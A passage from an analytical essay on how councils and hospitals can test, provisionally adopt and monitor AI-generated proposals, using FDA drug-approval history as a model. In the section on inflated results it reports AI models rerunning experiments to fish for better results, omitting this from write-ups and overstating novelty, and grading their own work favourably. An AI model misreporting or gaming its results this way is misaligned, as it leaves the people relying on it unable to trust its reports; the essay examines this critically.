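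The real share of useless drugs is probably lower than these limits. The model assumes that a company earns the full reward from an ineffective drug, but insurers may refuse to pay for it and patients may sue. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) extends the analysis to risk-averse companies and uncertain rewards, and proves a tighter limit.

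### When proposing costs almost nothing

When an AI system can write a proposal in minutes and somebody else pays for the trial, the proposer's costs offer little protection, and the same formula requires a much stricter test. Suppose a firm earns $100,000 if a city adopts its AI system's dispatch rule. If the firm had to pay $50,000 for the trial, *C*/4*R* would be 12.5%, and the city could use a fairly loose test. If the city pays and the firm spends only $20 on the submission, *C*/4*R* falls to 0.005%, or one in 20,000. To keep 90% power at that level, a trial would need about two and a half times as many calls as a trial at the 2.5% level. If the firm's cost were zero, no significance level would discourage it from submitting.

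The city could instead discourage useless proposals by charging the firm a deposit, which it gets back only if its rule passes. At a 2.5% significance level, a useless rule brings in $2,500 on average, so with a deposit of about $2,600 the firm would lose money on average by submitting one. The deposit would hardly deter a firm that believed its rule had an even chance of passing. But it could deter a small firm or a member of the public with a good idea, and it can't work when the proposer is the city manager's own office.

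Limiting the number of proposals also works inside an institution, because each weak proposal then takes the place of a better one. For 2027, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, allows each author to submit at most 20 papers, or only one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field.

The stricter limit for newcomers makes the rule depend on the author's record, but some newcomers will have more than one good idea. A cap of 20 also does little to restrain authors who would submit only one or two papers anyway.

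A council or hospital could also require someone to explain each proposal in person and answer questions about it. That takes little effort for someone who understands the proposal, but much more for someone who doesn't. Kingsland's city manager would have struggled to do this, having said that one would have to ask GPT where certain terms came from.

An institution should apply its limit to the office or firm that stands to gain from adoption, since anyone can open another chatbot account. The ambulance service would most naturally ration trials. If it can run only two a year, it could let each department nominate one proposal, which would give managers a reason to discard their weaker ideas before anyone spent money testing them.

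### Persuasive proposals and inflated results

An AI system that writes a proposal can also write the case for it, and a well-written case is weak evidence. Evidence favors a proposal only if it is more likely to appear when the proposal is good than when it is bad. If a chatbot can write equally convincing memos for starting antibiotics at a lower test reading and at a higher one, the persuasiveness of either memo shouldn't change the doctors' minds. The doctors can check whether it can by asking for both memos. Any facts in the memos, such as the result of a published trial, count as much as if a doctor had found them.

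Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, found a wide gap between how well AI recommendations read and how usable they are. They gave three language models evidence from British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious harm to children, and asked for recommendations to improve services. Experts in policy-making rated those from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When the model was given no worked example, its average scores on a scale from 1 to 3 were above 2.7 for fluency and close to 3 for coherence. But the experts considered only about 60% of the recommendations practical enough to act on. That figure reflects expert opinion and doesn't show whether the recommendations would have improved care.

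Newer models can produce real results, but they also exaggerate them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialized chips to invent a method for training AI models. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Fable's did not improve performance.

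Neither model's write-up made this clear. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also made existing ideas look new. Owen and Bye can't say how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whatever the cause, the effect is the same as trying ten versions of a rule and showing only the best.

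A model can also misreport a result through an ordinary mistake. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A hospital could act on the same kind of mistake if it let an AI system both set up a test and interpret the results.

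AI systems may be poor judges of their own work as well. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues. In that study, more advanced models were no less biased toward their own work and could be more biased, so an institution can't assume that the next model will grade itself more fairly.

The evidence from policy recommendations is less clear. Edwards and colleagues also had their three models grade the recommendations on how closely they matched ones written by people, and report that GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ gave their own work higher scores. But these two graders may simply have recognized the better recommendations, which happened to be their own. Averaged across the three sets of reports, the published scores from all three graders were highest for GPT-4o when the models wrote without a worked example, and for Command R+ when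 they wrote with one. None of the AI graders agreed closely with the human experts, which is the more useful finding.

### Who should run and judge the tests

Neither the proposer nor anyone who gains if the proposal passes should run the test that decides adoption or judge its result. Drug companies run their own trials, but under close FDA supervision that few councils or hospitals could match. Councils and hospitals usually pay for the test anyway, so they lose little by controlling it.

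Before the first call in the trial of the dispatch rule, the ambulance service should choose the outcome to measure, the length of the trial and the result that counts as a pass. A university department or a public auditor could then assign the districts by lot and count the deaths. A council as small as Kingsland's could ask the state or a neighboring county to find someone suitable. When the result depends on people's opinions, as when doctors judge whether a treatment plan is sensible, they shouldn't know which plan came from the AI system.

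The institution should also ask for the complete log of what the system tried. At Epoch, the transcripts revealed much more than the write-ups. From the log, the institution could tell whether a rule was the system's first attempt or its fortieth, and set the significance level accordingly. If the system's operator won't provide it, the institution should ignore the system's own results and rely only on a new test.

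An AI model from another developer can still help check a proposal by looking for errors, and a person can confirm any that it finds. Before an institution asks an AI grader whether a proposal will work, it should test the grader on 20 or 30 old proposals with known results and see how often it picks the better ones. The Petrie-Flom Center article on AI-designed drugs similarly argues that regulators should test the models companies use to support drug approval against what happened to real patients, not merely against other models.

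### Whether a good record can replace a trial

People often rely on a doctor or an engineer without asking for proof of each piece of advice, because the adviser has usually been right. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when people should treat an AI system the same way. The case for doing so, which philosophers call the track-record argument, is that you will be right most often if you replace your own judgment with that of a more reliable adviser, and that mixing the two makes you less accurate.

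Suppose an AI system answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a hospital's staff answer 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. The system and the staff will disagree on 34% of questions, and the system will be right in about four out of five of those cases. If the staff always overrule it, the final answer will be right 70% of the time. If they overrule it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, the final answer will be right 80% of the time. They would do best by never overruling it, unless they can tell which disagreements it is likely to get wrong.

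Lange thinks they sometimes can. An adviser with a good record may still lack a fact that a less expert person knows, and people may wrongly assume that a successful AI system has already considered it. An AI system also gives fewer signs of trouble than a human expert, who might hesitate or give a reason that makes no sense. Doctors who always accept its answer may eventually lose the knowledge needed to notice a mistake.

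Lange therefore proposes that people defer to a system with demonstrated reliability by default, but hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- An equally reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The person has a relevant reason that the system plausibly didn't consider.

In the ambulance service, a dispatcher who knows that a bridge floods would have such a reason. The exception is easy to abuse because anyone who dislikes a proposal can claim the system overlooked something. The service should therefore ask what the system overlooked and whether it would change the result. Lange also expects few current AI systems to qualify for deference. Narrow systems that read medical scans come closest, if they have passed clinical tests and doctors can question odd results.

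A scan-reading system can build a record quickly because it reads thousands of scans and a biopsy may soon show whether it was right. A system that proposes dispatch rules may get only one result a year. The record also has to consist of measured results. Kingsland adopted several of ChatGPT's rules almost unchanged, but nobody measured their effects, so their adoption shows only that Kingsland approved of them.

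An institution with a real record can use the hit rate as its prior. The table shows how much evidence a new dispatch rule would then need to meet the two thresholds calculated earlier, 33% if a bad rule would last one year and 71% if it would last five.

| System's hit rate | Evidence needed at the 33% threshold | Evidence needed at the 71% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 to 1 | 248 to 1 |
| 5% | 9.5 to 1 | 48 to 1 |
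| 20% | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 50% | None | 2.5 to 1 |
| 80% | None | None |

So a good record can in principle replace a trial, even if it isn't perfect. If seven of a system's ten earlier rules proved better, the service could be 95% confident that the hit rate was at least 39%, which is above the lower threshold. If all ten did, it could be equally confident that the rate was at least 74%, which is above both thresholds. But these figures depend on three assumptions, each of which can easily be false: that the next proposal is like the earlier ones, that the same system wrote it, and that the earlier results were independent of one another.

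A good record on one kind of question is weak evidence that a system's proposals on another kind will be good. A system that has improved the choice of ambulance for each call might next propose closing a station, which would affect how far crews travel and where they live, and which the public might not accept. Even within one kind of question, a system may find the easy improvements first, so its later proposals could succeed less often than its earlier ones.

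Developers also replace models faster than institutions can test proposals. They released new models before Epoch had finished writing up its study of AI research. A year-long dispatch trial will often produce a result for a model that the service no longer uses. The new version may well be better, but the service can't confirm this by giving it old problems, because the model may have learned the answers. Owen and Bye found signs that the newer models had memorized details of the human method they were supposed to invent. The service would need to test the new version on problems with unpublished results.

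A system's proposals can also share the same error, which makes a long record less informative than it looks. If a system evaluates every rule by average response time, all ten of its rules may serve the same rural callers poorly, and ten trials in compact cities would never reveal it. If the results of the ten trials have a correlation of 0.3, the formula used for cluster trials implies that they provide about as much information as three independent trials. The danger grows when many cities use the same model, because one mistaken assumption could affect all of them at once. A second AI system might not flag the mistake, since it may have learned from the same data, which weakens Lange's third safeguard.

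A good record should therefore usually reduce testing rather than eliminate it. A service could accept a three-month trial for a proposal from a reliable system where it would require a year for one from an unknown system. If it lets some rules skip the trial, it should still test a few chosen at random. Otherwise the record will stop growing, and whoever runs the system will know that a weak proposal can be adopted because earlier ones were good.

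### Why biosimilars need fewer trials

Medical regulators sometimes require less evidence because of what people already know, as with biosimilars, which are near copies of existing biological medicines. Sarfaraz Niazi, who co-wrote the Petrie-Flom Center article, has argued that trials of effectiveness in patients may be unnecessary once detailed comparison has shown that a biosimilar closely matches the original. The article reports that the FDA increasingly recognizes this.

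The argument for fewer trials depends on the product closely resembling another that has been shown to work in patients, and the maker's record plays no part in it. A company that has already sold ten successful biosimilars must still show that the eleventh matches its original. If it then invents a drug that acts on an untested target, it can't use those successes as evidence that the new drug works.

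An AI proposal can also qualify, whatever the system's hit rate, if it copies a rule that passed a large trial elsewhere. But if the system has changed the rule, for example by lowering the test reading at which a ward starts antibiotics, the earlier trial can't settle whether the change is safe, because it affects the part of the rule most likely to influence the result. Resemblance to an untested rule is much weaker evidence. Kingsland's data-center ordinance closely followed DeKalb County's draft, but DeKalb had neither tested nor adopted it, so Kingsland had no results to rely on.

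## Adopting a proposal provisionally

An institution that can't tell whether a proposal is better than its present practice can adopt the proposal provisionally, in one area or for a limited time, on condition that somebody gathers the evidence to settle the question. Drug regulators have done this for more than 30 years, but companies have often been slow to produce the evidence they promised.

### What AIDS patients won in 1992

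The activists who surrounded the FDA's headquarters in 1988 argued that slow approval was itself a danger to the sick. Siegel and Roberts, in *Reforming FDA Policy*, treated their complaint as a dramatic example of a general problem with strict approval rules. In April 1992 the agency adopted a "parallel track" policy, which let patients take experimental drugs while trials continued. It issued the rule on accelerated approval that December, according to Randall's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process* (2001).

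Accelerated approval is for drugs that treat serious conditions. The company must show an effect on a surrogate outcome that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, though nobody has yet proved the link. For an HIV drug, the surrogate could be a count of immune cells in the blood. For a cancer drug, it is often the share of patients whose tumors shrink.

In return, the company has to run a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug helps patients live longer or better. If it does, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails or stalls, the agency asks the company to withdraw the drug, or just the use in question, and can start proceedings if the company refuses, which is rare. According to *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, manufacturers requested 92% of withdrawals.

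### How many approvals held up, and how late the proof came

The FDA's accelerated approval pathway brought early HIV drugs to patients sooner, but most of its approvals since 2012 have been for cancer. Ian Liu and colleagues followed 46 cancer approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, so every company had more than five years to finish its trial. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) reports that confirmatory trials showed a clinical benefit for 20 of the 46 (43%). The FDA nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval. Another 10 left the market, and 7 were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

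RAPS's *Study* describes an analysis of 177 follow-up trials, 54% of which missed their due date. The 24 late trials that had finished did so a median of 1.8 years behind schedule. Delays also affect regular approvals that come with a required study. Four years after the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, its maker had enrolled 21 of the 300 patients needed for a safety study (Hilzenrath, 2026, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*). Most companies do seem to finish eventually, since RAPS's *Study* (2026) reports completed studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had such requirements.

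Approval itself causes some of the delay. Once patients can get a drug from their own doctor, fewer will join a trial that might assign them something else. In the FDA's cancer data, converting from accelerated to full approval took an average of three years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 4.9 years when it started later, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*.

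Companies that doubt their drug also have less reason to hurry its trial, because they can sell the drug until the trial fails. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that, among 102 cancer approvals converted to full approval, the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest. An institution should therefore treat a late study as a mild warning about the proposal.

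A recent withdrawal shows how long the whole process can take even when nobody resists. The FDA approved Zepzelca for a type of lung cancer in June 2020 because it shrank tumors. In June 2026 its maker announced that patients on the drug had lived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months on older chemotherapy. The agency withdrew that use on September 30, Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports. The last step took under four months, but doctors had been prescribing the drug for six years. (It did cause fewer serious side effects than chemotherapy, so some patients may still have preferred it.)

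### Makena and Aduhelm

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011, based mainly on one trial in which 36% of the women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The trial used early delivery as a surrogate for the babies' health, the outcome that mattered. A confirmatory trial with about 1,700 women was already under way but did not finish until 2018. The company recruited most of the women abroad because American doctors were by then prescribing the drug widely.

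In March 2019 the company announced that the trial had found no benefit. About 11% of the women in each group had delivered before 35 weeks, and the babies whose mothers took the drug were no healthier. The FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the company contested it, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023, four years after the failed trial. The dispute took 30 months (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*). The company argued that women in the confirmatory trial had been at lower risk than American patients. That was a reasonable point, but the early approval had helped to cause the problem by making American women hard to recruit.

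The FDA misused the accelerated pathway at the approval stage with Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. Biogen had already run two large trials that measured patients' mental decline, and only one showed a benefit, a slight one at the higher dose. The agency's outside advisers voted against approval. In June 2021 the FDA used the pathway to approve the drug anyway, because it cleared amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, from the brain. Three advisers resigned in protest (Marks, 2022, *Automating FDA Regulation*).

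Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for Aduhelm, and Medicare decided to pay only for patients in studies. The company had until about 2030 to report the results of its confirmatory trial. In early 2024 it dropped the drug and ended the trial, which left unanswered whether the drug helped patients.

A surrogate is useful while the real outcome is still unknown, but the FDA turned to one after Biogen had measured the real outcome and got disappointing results. An ambulance service would make the same mistake if it adopted a dispatch rule because response times had improved, after a trial of the rule had found no clear fall in deaths.

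### What the 2022 reform changed

In December 2022, after the Aduhelm dispute, Congress gave the FDA more control over confirmatory trials. The agency can now refuse approval until the trial is under way, and it has a faster procedure for withdrawing it. Companies must report their progress every 180 days instead of once a year.

Critics objected that most of these powers are optional, according to NPR's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023). The FDA has since narrowed its discretion a little. In 2025 guidance quoted by Clinical Leader (2026), it said that when it requires a trial to be under way, it does not intend to approve the drug until the trial is.

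The reform seems to have worked best at the beginning of the process. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* reports that 10 of 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory trial running or finished. Withdrawals have also increased, with Kaltenboeck and colleagues counting six for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. But the FDA had begun pressing companies to withdraw failed drugs before the law changed, so the reform can't have caused the whole increase.

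The new withdrawal procedure has been tested in one contested case. The FDA removed Pepaxto, a blood-cancer drug, seven months after proposing to do so, much faster than it removed Makena. But a critic quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why journalists should scrutinize the FDA's accelerated drug approval process* described the Pepaxto decision as relatively easy.

Faster procedures also make no difference when the FDA doesn't want to use them. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because it raised a muscle protein to less than 1% of its normal level, though key FDA staff thought at least 10% was needed. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that its maker, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirming a benefit and still sells the drug. The FDA also gave full approval to Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease after it missed the main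 goal of its confirmatory trial.

Companies can sometimes avoid the conditions. A study of 385 cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025 found that most were regular approvals for new uses of existing drugs, based on surrogate endpoints. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports that the researchers worry this removes the "safety net" of a required trial. A hospital could create the same gap if it attached strict conditions to provisional adoption but let its ordinary committees approve similar proposals without any.

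### Two readings of the same record

In *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), who work for the drug company Amgen, call the program largely successful. Of 278 accelerated approvals, the FDA had converted half to regular approval, in a median of 3.2 years, and 12% had ended in withdrawal. Most of the rest were recent. Only 30 had been pending for more than 3.2 years, and 22 of those were on schedule. The researchers regard the withdrawals as an expected result of approving drugs quickly.

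Some of these figures make the program look better than it is. Of the 22 approvals on schedule, 12 were so only because the FDA had accepted new deadlines. Beakes-Read and colleagues also report that the median time to withdrawal fell from about ten years to 3.5 years. But they stopped counting in 2021, so a drug from 2015 could count toward the later median only if it had left the market within about six years. The comparison therefore exaggerates the improvement, though some of it is probably real.

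Critics mainly object that conversion to regular approval does not prove benefit. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that for 61% of the 38 drugs it examined, every confirmatory trial used another surrogate as its main outcome. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) studied 90 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. The FDA had converted 51 of them, but only 25 of those had evidence of longer survival.

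They also estimated that early access gave patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, about 76,000 additional years of life and cost the program $20.1 billion. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the added years, and nearly half of the patients took drugs for uses with no survival benefit.

Both sides can be right about this record. A few very good drugs can justify many disappointing ones, and 76,000 years of life is a large gain. But the loss from the disappointing drugs depends on how long they stay provisional. In breast cancer, Naci and colleagues found that uses with a survival benefit took an average of 16 months to reach conversion or withdrawal, while uses without one took 36, giving the weaker drugs more than twice as long to reach patients. Earlier confirmatory trials would have reduced that loss without denying anyone the good drugs.

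### Widening use as the evidence arrives

Accelerated approval still expands a drug's use in one step, from a few trial patients to everyone whose doctor prescribes it. *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) proposes letting use grow with the evidence. Manski points out that a mistaken rejection is usually permanent because nobody collects more data, whereas continued use may reveal a mistaken approval.

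The proposal applies the minimax regret criterion again each year. If the average result of the old treatment is known, the share of patients who should get the new one is

share = (best possible result − old result) / (best possible result − worst possible result)

In Manski's example, patients on the old treatment live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years. At first nobody knows anything about the new treatment, so its average could be anywhere from 0 to 5 years, and the share of patients assigned to it is (5 − 3.5)/5, or 30%. After 10% of the patients on it die in the first year, its average must lie between 0.9 and 4.5 years, and the range keeps narrowing as more results arrive.

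| Years of results | Possible average survival on the new treatment | Share of new patients who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 years | 30% |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% |

American regulators can't assign treatments to the whole population, so Manski suggests a limited license. A company could sell up to a set quantity of a treatment for a fixed period while it ran a trial long enough to measure the outcome that matters. The FDA would reset the quantity each year.

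Limiting a drug's sale can be justified while nobody yet knows whether the drug is good or harmful. This answers Healthcare Economist's objection that it is hard to justify limiting a good drug, or selling one at all if it may be harmful. Its point about cost is stronger, since longer trials would make drugs more expensive to develop.

Another objection is that it would be unfair to give similar patients different treatments. Manski replies that each patient would have had the same chance as the others, as with jury service or a draft lottery. He acknowledges that a planner who is willing to state a probability and wants the best average result for the present patients would give everyone whichever treatment looks better. The reason for such a planner to split the patients is that the institution learns from the results.

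### What half the calls would tell the ambulance service

The ambulance service can quantify the value of that learning. Its new dispatch rule saves 400 lives a year if it is good and causes 200 additional deaths a year if it is harmful. If the chance that the rule is good is one-third, which is the adoption threshold, adopting it everywhere has an expected gain of zero. If the service instead randomly assigns half the calls to the new rule for a year, the possible gain and loss both halve, and the expected gain that year is still zero. But the service also gets trial results that full adoption would not have provided.

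The table gives the expected number of lives saved each year, compared with keeping the old rule. The estimates assume a one-year trial with 90% power, after which the service adopts the new rule everywhere if it passes and drops it if it fails.

| Chance that the rule is better | Adopt everywhere now | Half the calls, first year | Half the calls, each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −194 | −97 | +4 |
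| 20% | −80 | −40 | +72 |
| One third | 0 | 0 | +120 |
| 50% | +100 | +50 | +180 |
| 80% | +280 | +140 | +288 |

At 20%, the service would reject the rule under the threshold formula, yet a year of provisional adoption is worthwhile because later gains would offset the expected loss of 40 lives within about seven months of the trial's end. At 1%, offsetting the loss would take about 27 years, so the service should reject the rule or first look for evidence that risks fewer lives. At 80%, the service should adopt the rule outright, because holding back half the calls would sacrifice 140 expected lives in the first year to gain eight in each later year.

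Provisional adoption is therefore most useful in the middle of the range. With only a tenth of the calls, the harmful version would cause 20 extra deaths in a year instead of 100, but the trial would take nearly three times as long to give an equally reliable answer.

### Terms to settle before the start

The drug record suggests which terms matter for an AI system's proposal. The table shows the terms the ambulance service could write if it has to assign whole districts, which would lengthen the trial to about a year and a half.

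| Term | What the service could write |
|---|---|
| Limited area | A weekly lottery puts half of the 20 districts under the new rule, and the others use the old one. |
| End date | The new rule lapses after 20 months unless the service decides to keep it. |
| Required study | A university department counts deaths within 30 days under each rule, starting with the first call. |
| Stopping rule | The old rule returns everywhere if, after 100,000 calls, the new one has at least 45 more deaths. |
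| Named person | The medical director decides, and had no part in proposing the rule or buying the software. |

The study should start on the first day, because confirmatory trials finished much sooner when they were already running at approval. It should also measure deaths, because an AI system's forecast of lives saved would not replace an actual count. Marks compares computer simulations to surrogate outcomes, since both let a regulator do without direct evidence.

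A stopping rule for harm can be fairly loose. If calls are independent, the limit of 45 deaths would stop the harmful version slightly more than half the time at that check, and the good version less than once in a thousand. Stopping early for success needs more caution. If the service checked the results monthly and adopted the new rule the first time it passed at the 2.5% level, a useless rule would have about a 10% chance of passing within the year. Both limits have to be written down before the first call, because supporters of the new rule could otherwise blame 45 deaths on influenza.

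The terms should also stop the supplier from updating the dispatch software during the trial.

An end date on a provisional rule helps only if the rule's effects end when the rule does. In Kingsland, a data center built under an 18-month ordinance would have outlasted the ordinance, so allowing only one permit until someone had measured the noise would have protected residents better than the end date. A housing office that tries out a risk score has the same problem, because it can't reasonably evict the families it housed during the trial once the trial ends.

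### How a temporary rule becomes permanent

An accelerated approval continues until somebody ends it, so delay favors the company. Under Manski's license, sales would have to stop unless the FDA renewed the license, so delay would favor the old treatment. An institution that adopts a proposal provisionally should generally let the adoption expire unless it is renewed, with a deadline that leaves time to analyze the results.

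An end date can still become a formality. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, extended them briefly, and made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. To make routine renewal less likely, the ambulance service could require the study to be finished before any vote to keep the rule, and allow at most one short extension.

After a year, a rule adopted provisionally is in the manual, and recent recruits have never used another. It has become the established practice and now benefits from the status quo bias that once counted against it.

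Staff can also lose the skills they would need to return to the old practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that when doctors at four Polish centers performed colonoscopies without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28% of them before the centers introduced an AI detection tool and in 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomizing, so something else may have changed, but a fall of that size is a reason to have staff keep practicing without AI.

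Money already spent on software and training can't be recovered whichever rule the service keeps, so it shouldn't affect the decision. In practice it does, particularly when the managers who spent it would have to admit a mistake. The service can limit the problem by renting the software for the trial period instead of signing a five-year contract, and by setting aside money at the start to cover the cost of switching back. It could also withhold part of the supplier's fee until the study is complete, giving the supplier a reason to hurry that drug companies often lack.

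The weekly lottery would also keep dispatchers practiced in both rules, because every district would return to the old one about every other week. Frequent switching might confuse them at first, so the service should test it in one or two districts before the trial begins.

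## Monitoring after adoption and reversing a mistake

A proposal that has passed a trial and a period of provisional adoption can still do undetected harm. Some harms are too rare to appear in a trial, and others take longer to appear than the trial lasts. Post-adoption surveillance is the planned measurement of a change's effects once it is in force, combined with the power to reverse it.

### What a trial without any harm leaves open

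Suppose *n* people take part in a trial and none suffers a particular harm. If the true rate of the harm is *r*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/*n*.

Most pivotal drug trials enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If 1,000 people take a drug and none has liver failure, the rate could still be 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 cases among the first million users. The year-long ambulance trial applied the new dispatch rule to about 98,000 calls. If the software lost none of them, it could still lose one call in 33,000, or about six a year.

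In this formula, *n* has to be the number of real opportunities for the harm to happen. If the new rule fails only when a certain bridge floods, a year without a flood provides no evidence about that failure, however many calls the service took. The formula also doesn't apply to harms such as heart attacks, which some patients will suffer whatever drug they take. A trial has to compare rates to detect those harms. The best-known drug withdrawal of recent decades involved a harm that was both common and slow to appear.

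### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. It seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than ibuprofen. Kweder, then deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken Vioxx in the studies behind the approval, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes.

The first warning came from VIGOR, a trial Merck had designed to study stomach problems. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either a high dose of Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives the heart attack rates as 0.5% on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, because a placebo would have left patients in pain, so the trial could not settle whether naproxen had protected the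 heart or Vioxx had harmed it.

Merck gave the FDA these results in June 2000, but the agency did not change the drug's label until April 2002. In the meantime, the FDA sent Merck a warning letter for playing down the heart findings when promoting the drug, according to The New York Sun's *Key Events in the Saga of Vioxx*. The new label described the risk but did not list it under "Warnings". David Graham, an FDA drug-safety researcher, complained in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

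The trial that settled the question was also designed for another purpose, to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon, but this one had a placebo group. Its safety monitors halted it in September 2004 because patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes, a difference that appeared only after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide that month. An earlier placebo comparison, in Alzheimer's patients, had shown no increase at 14 months.

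Kweder credited the discovery to the FDA's vigilance, since the agency had insisted that Merck's long trials track heart problems. That is partly fair, but doctors went on prescribing the drug for four years after the first warning. More than 80 million people took it. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, say it could have caused 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That figure is almost certainly too high, because it applies the excess risk found in a long trial to everyone who took the drug, even those who took it for only a few weeks. Graham and colleagues estimated in The Lancet in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

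### The 2007 law and Sentinel

In September 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require safety studies and label changes after approval. It also told the agency to build a system that searches medical records for harm instead of waiting for reports. According to the FDA, the law's targets were data on 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012.

The result was Sentinel, which mainly uses insurance claims. Each insurer keeps its own records in a common format. The FDA's contractor sends the insurers a program, they run it, and they return summary results. By April 2024 the records covered 128.7 million currently insured people, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

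FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025) reports that the agency has completed 784 Sentinel analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 label changes, four public safety communications and one product withdrawal. The analyses are also useful for ruling out false alarms, which is much of the work. In 2019 a pregnancy registry suggested that modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, might cause heart defects in babies. Sentinel's much larger set of records showed no such link.

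The FDA has also used Sentinel to relax rules that had become too strict. From 2015, patients could get clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy white blood cells, only through a program that checked their blood tests. Partly because of Sentinel's data on how often this harm occurred, an advisory committee voted 14 to 1 that the program's record-keeping was unnecessary. The FDA ended the program in June 2025. Other institutions can likewise use surveillance to identify safeguards whose burden outweighs the harm they prevent.

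Sentinel's main weakness is its reliance on insurance claims, which contain little clinical detail. Between 2022 and 2024 the FDA judged the system insufficient to study 134 safety concerns. Sentinel has also had little success so far in finding unsuspected harms. Open-ended searches on eight products have produced two alerts that the FDA investigated, and it closed both after a first review.

### How often new problems appear

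Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. New safety problems affected 32% of them (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). There were 123 safety events: 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Problems were more common among drugs with accelerated approval and those approved close to a review deadline, which fits the pattern Carpenter and colleagues had found.

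Only three drugs were withdrawn, and in most cases doctors kept using the drug with a better idea of whom it might hurt, so the 32% rate is not the share of approvals that were mistakes. The rate also depends on what counts as a problem. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* also counts ordinary new warnings, and by that measure 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had a problem, with the first typically appearing after 2.2 years.

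An institution that adopts many AI proposals should expect something similar. Many of the good proposals will need a correction within a few years, such as an exception for a group the rule serves badly. A plan that allows only for keeping or abandoning a rule would miss most of these corrections.

### Voluntary reports and searches of records

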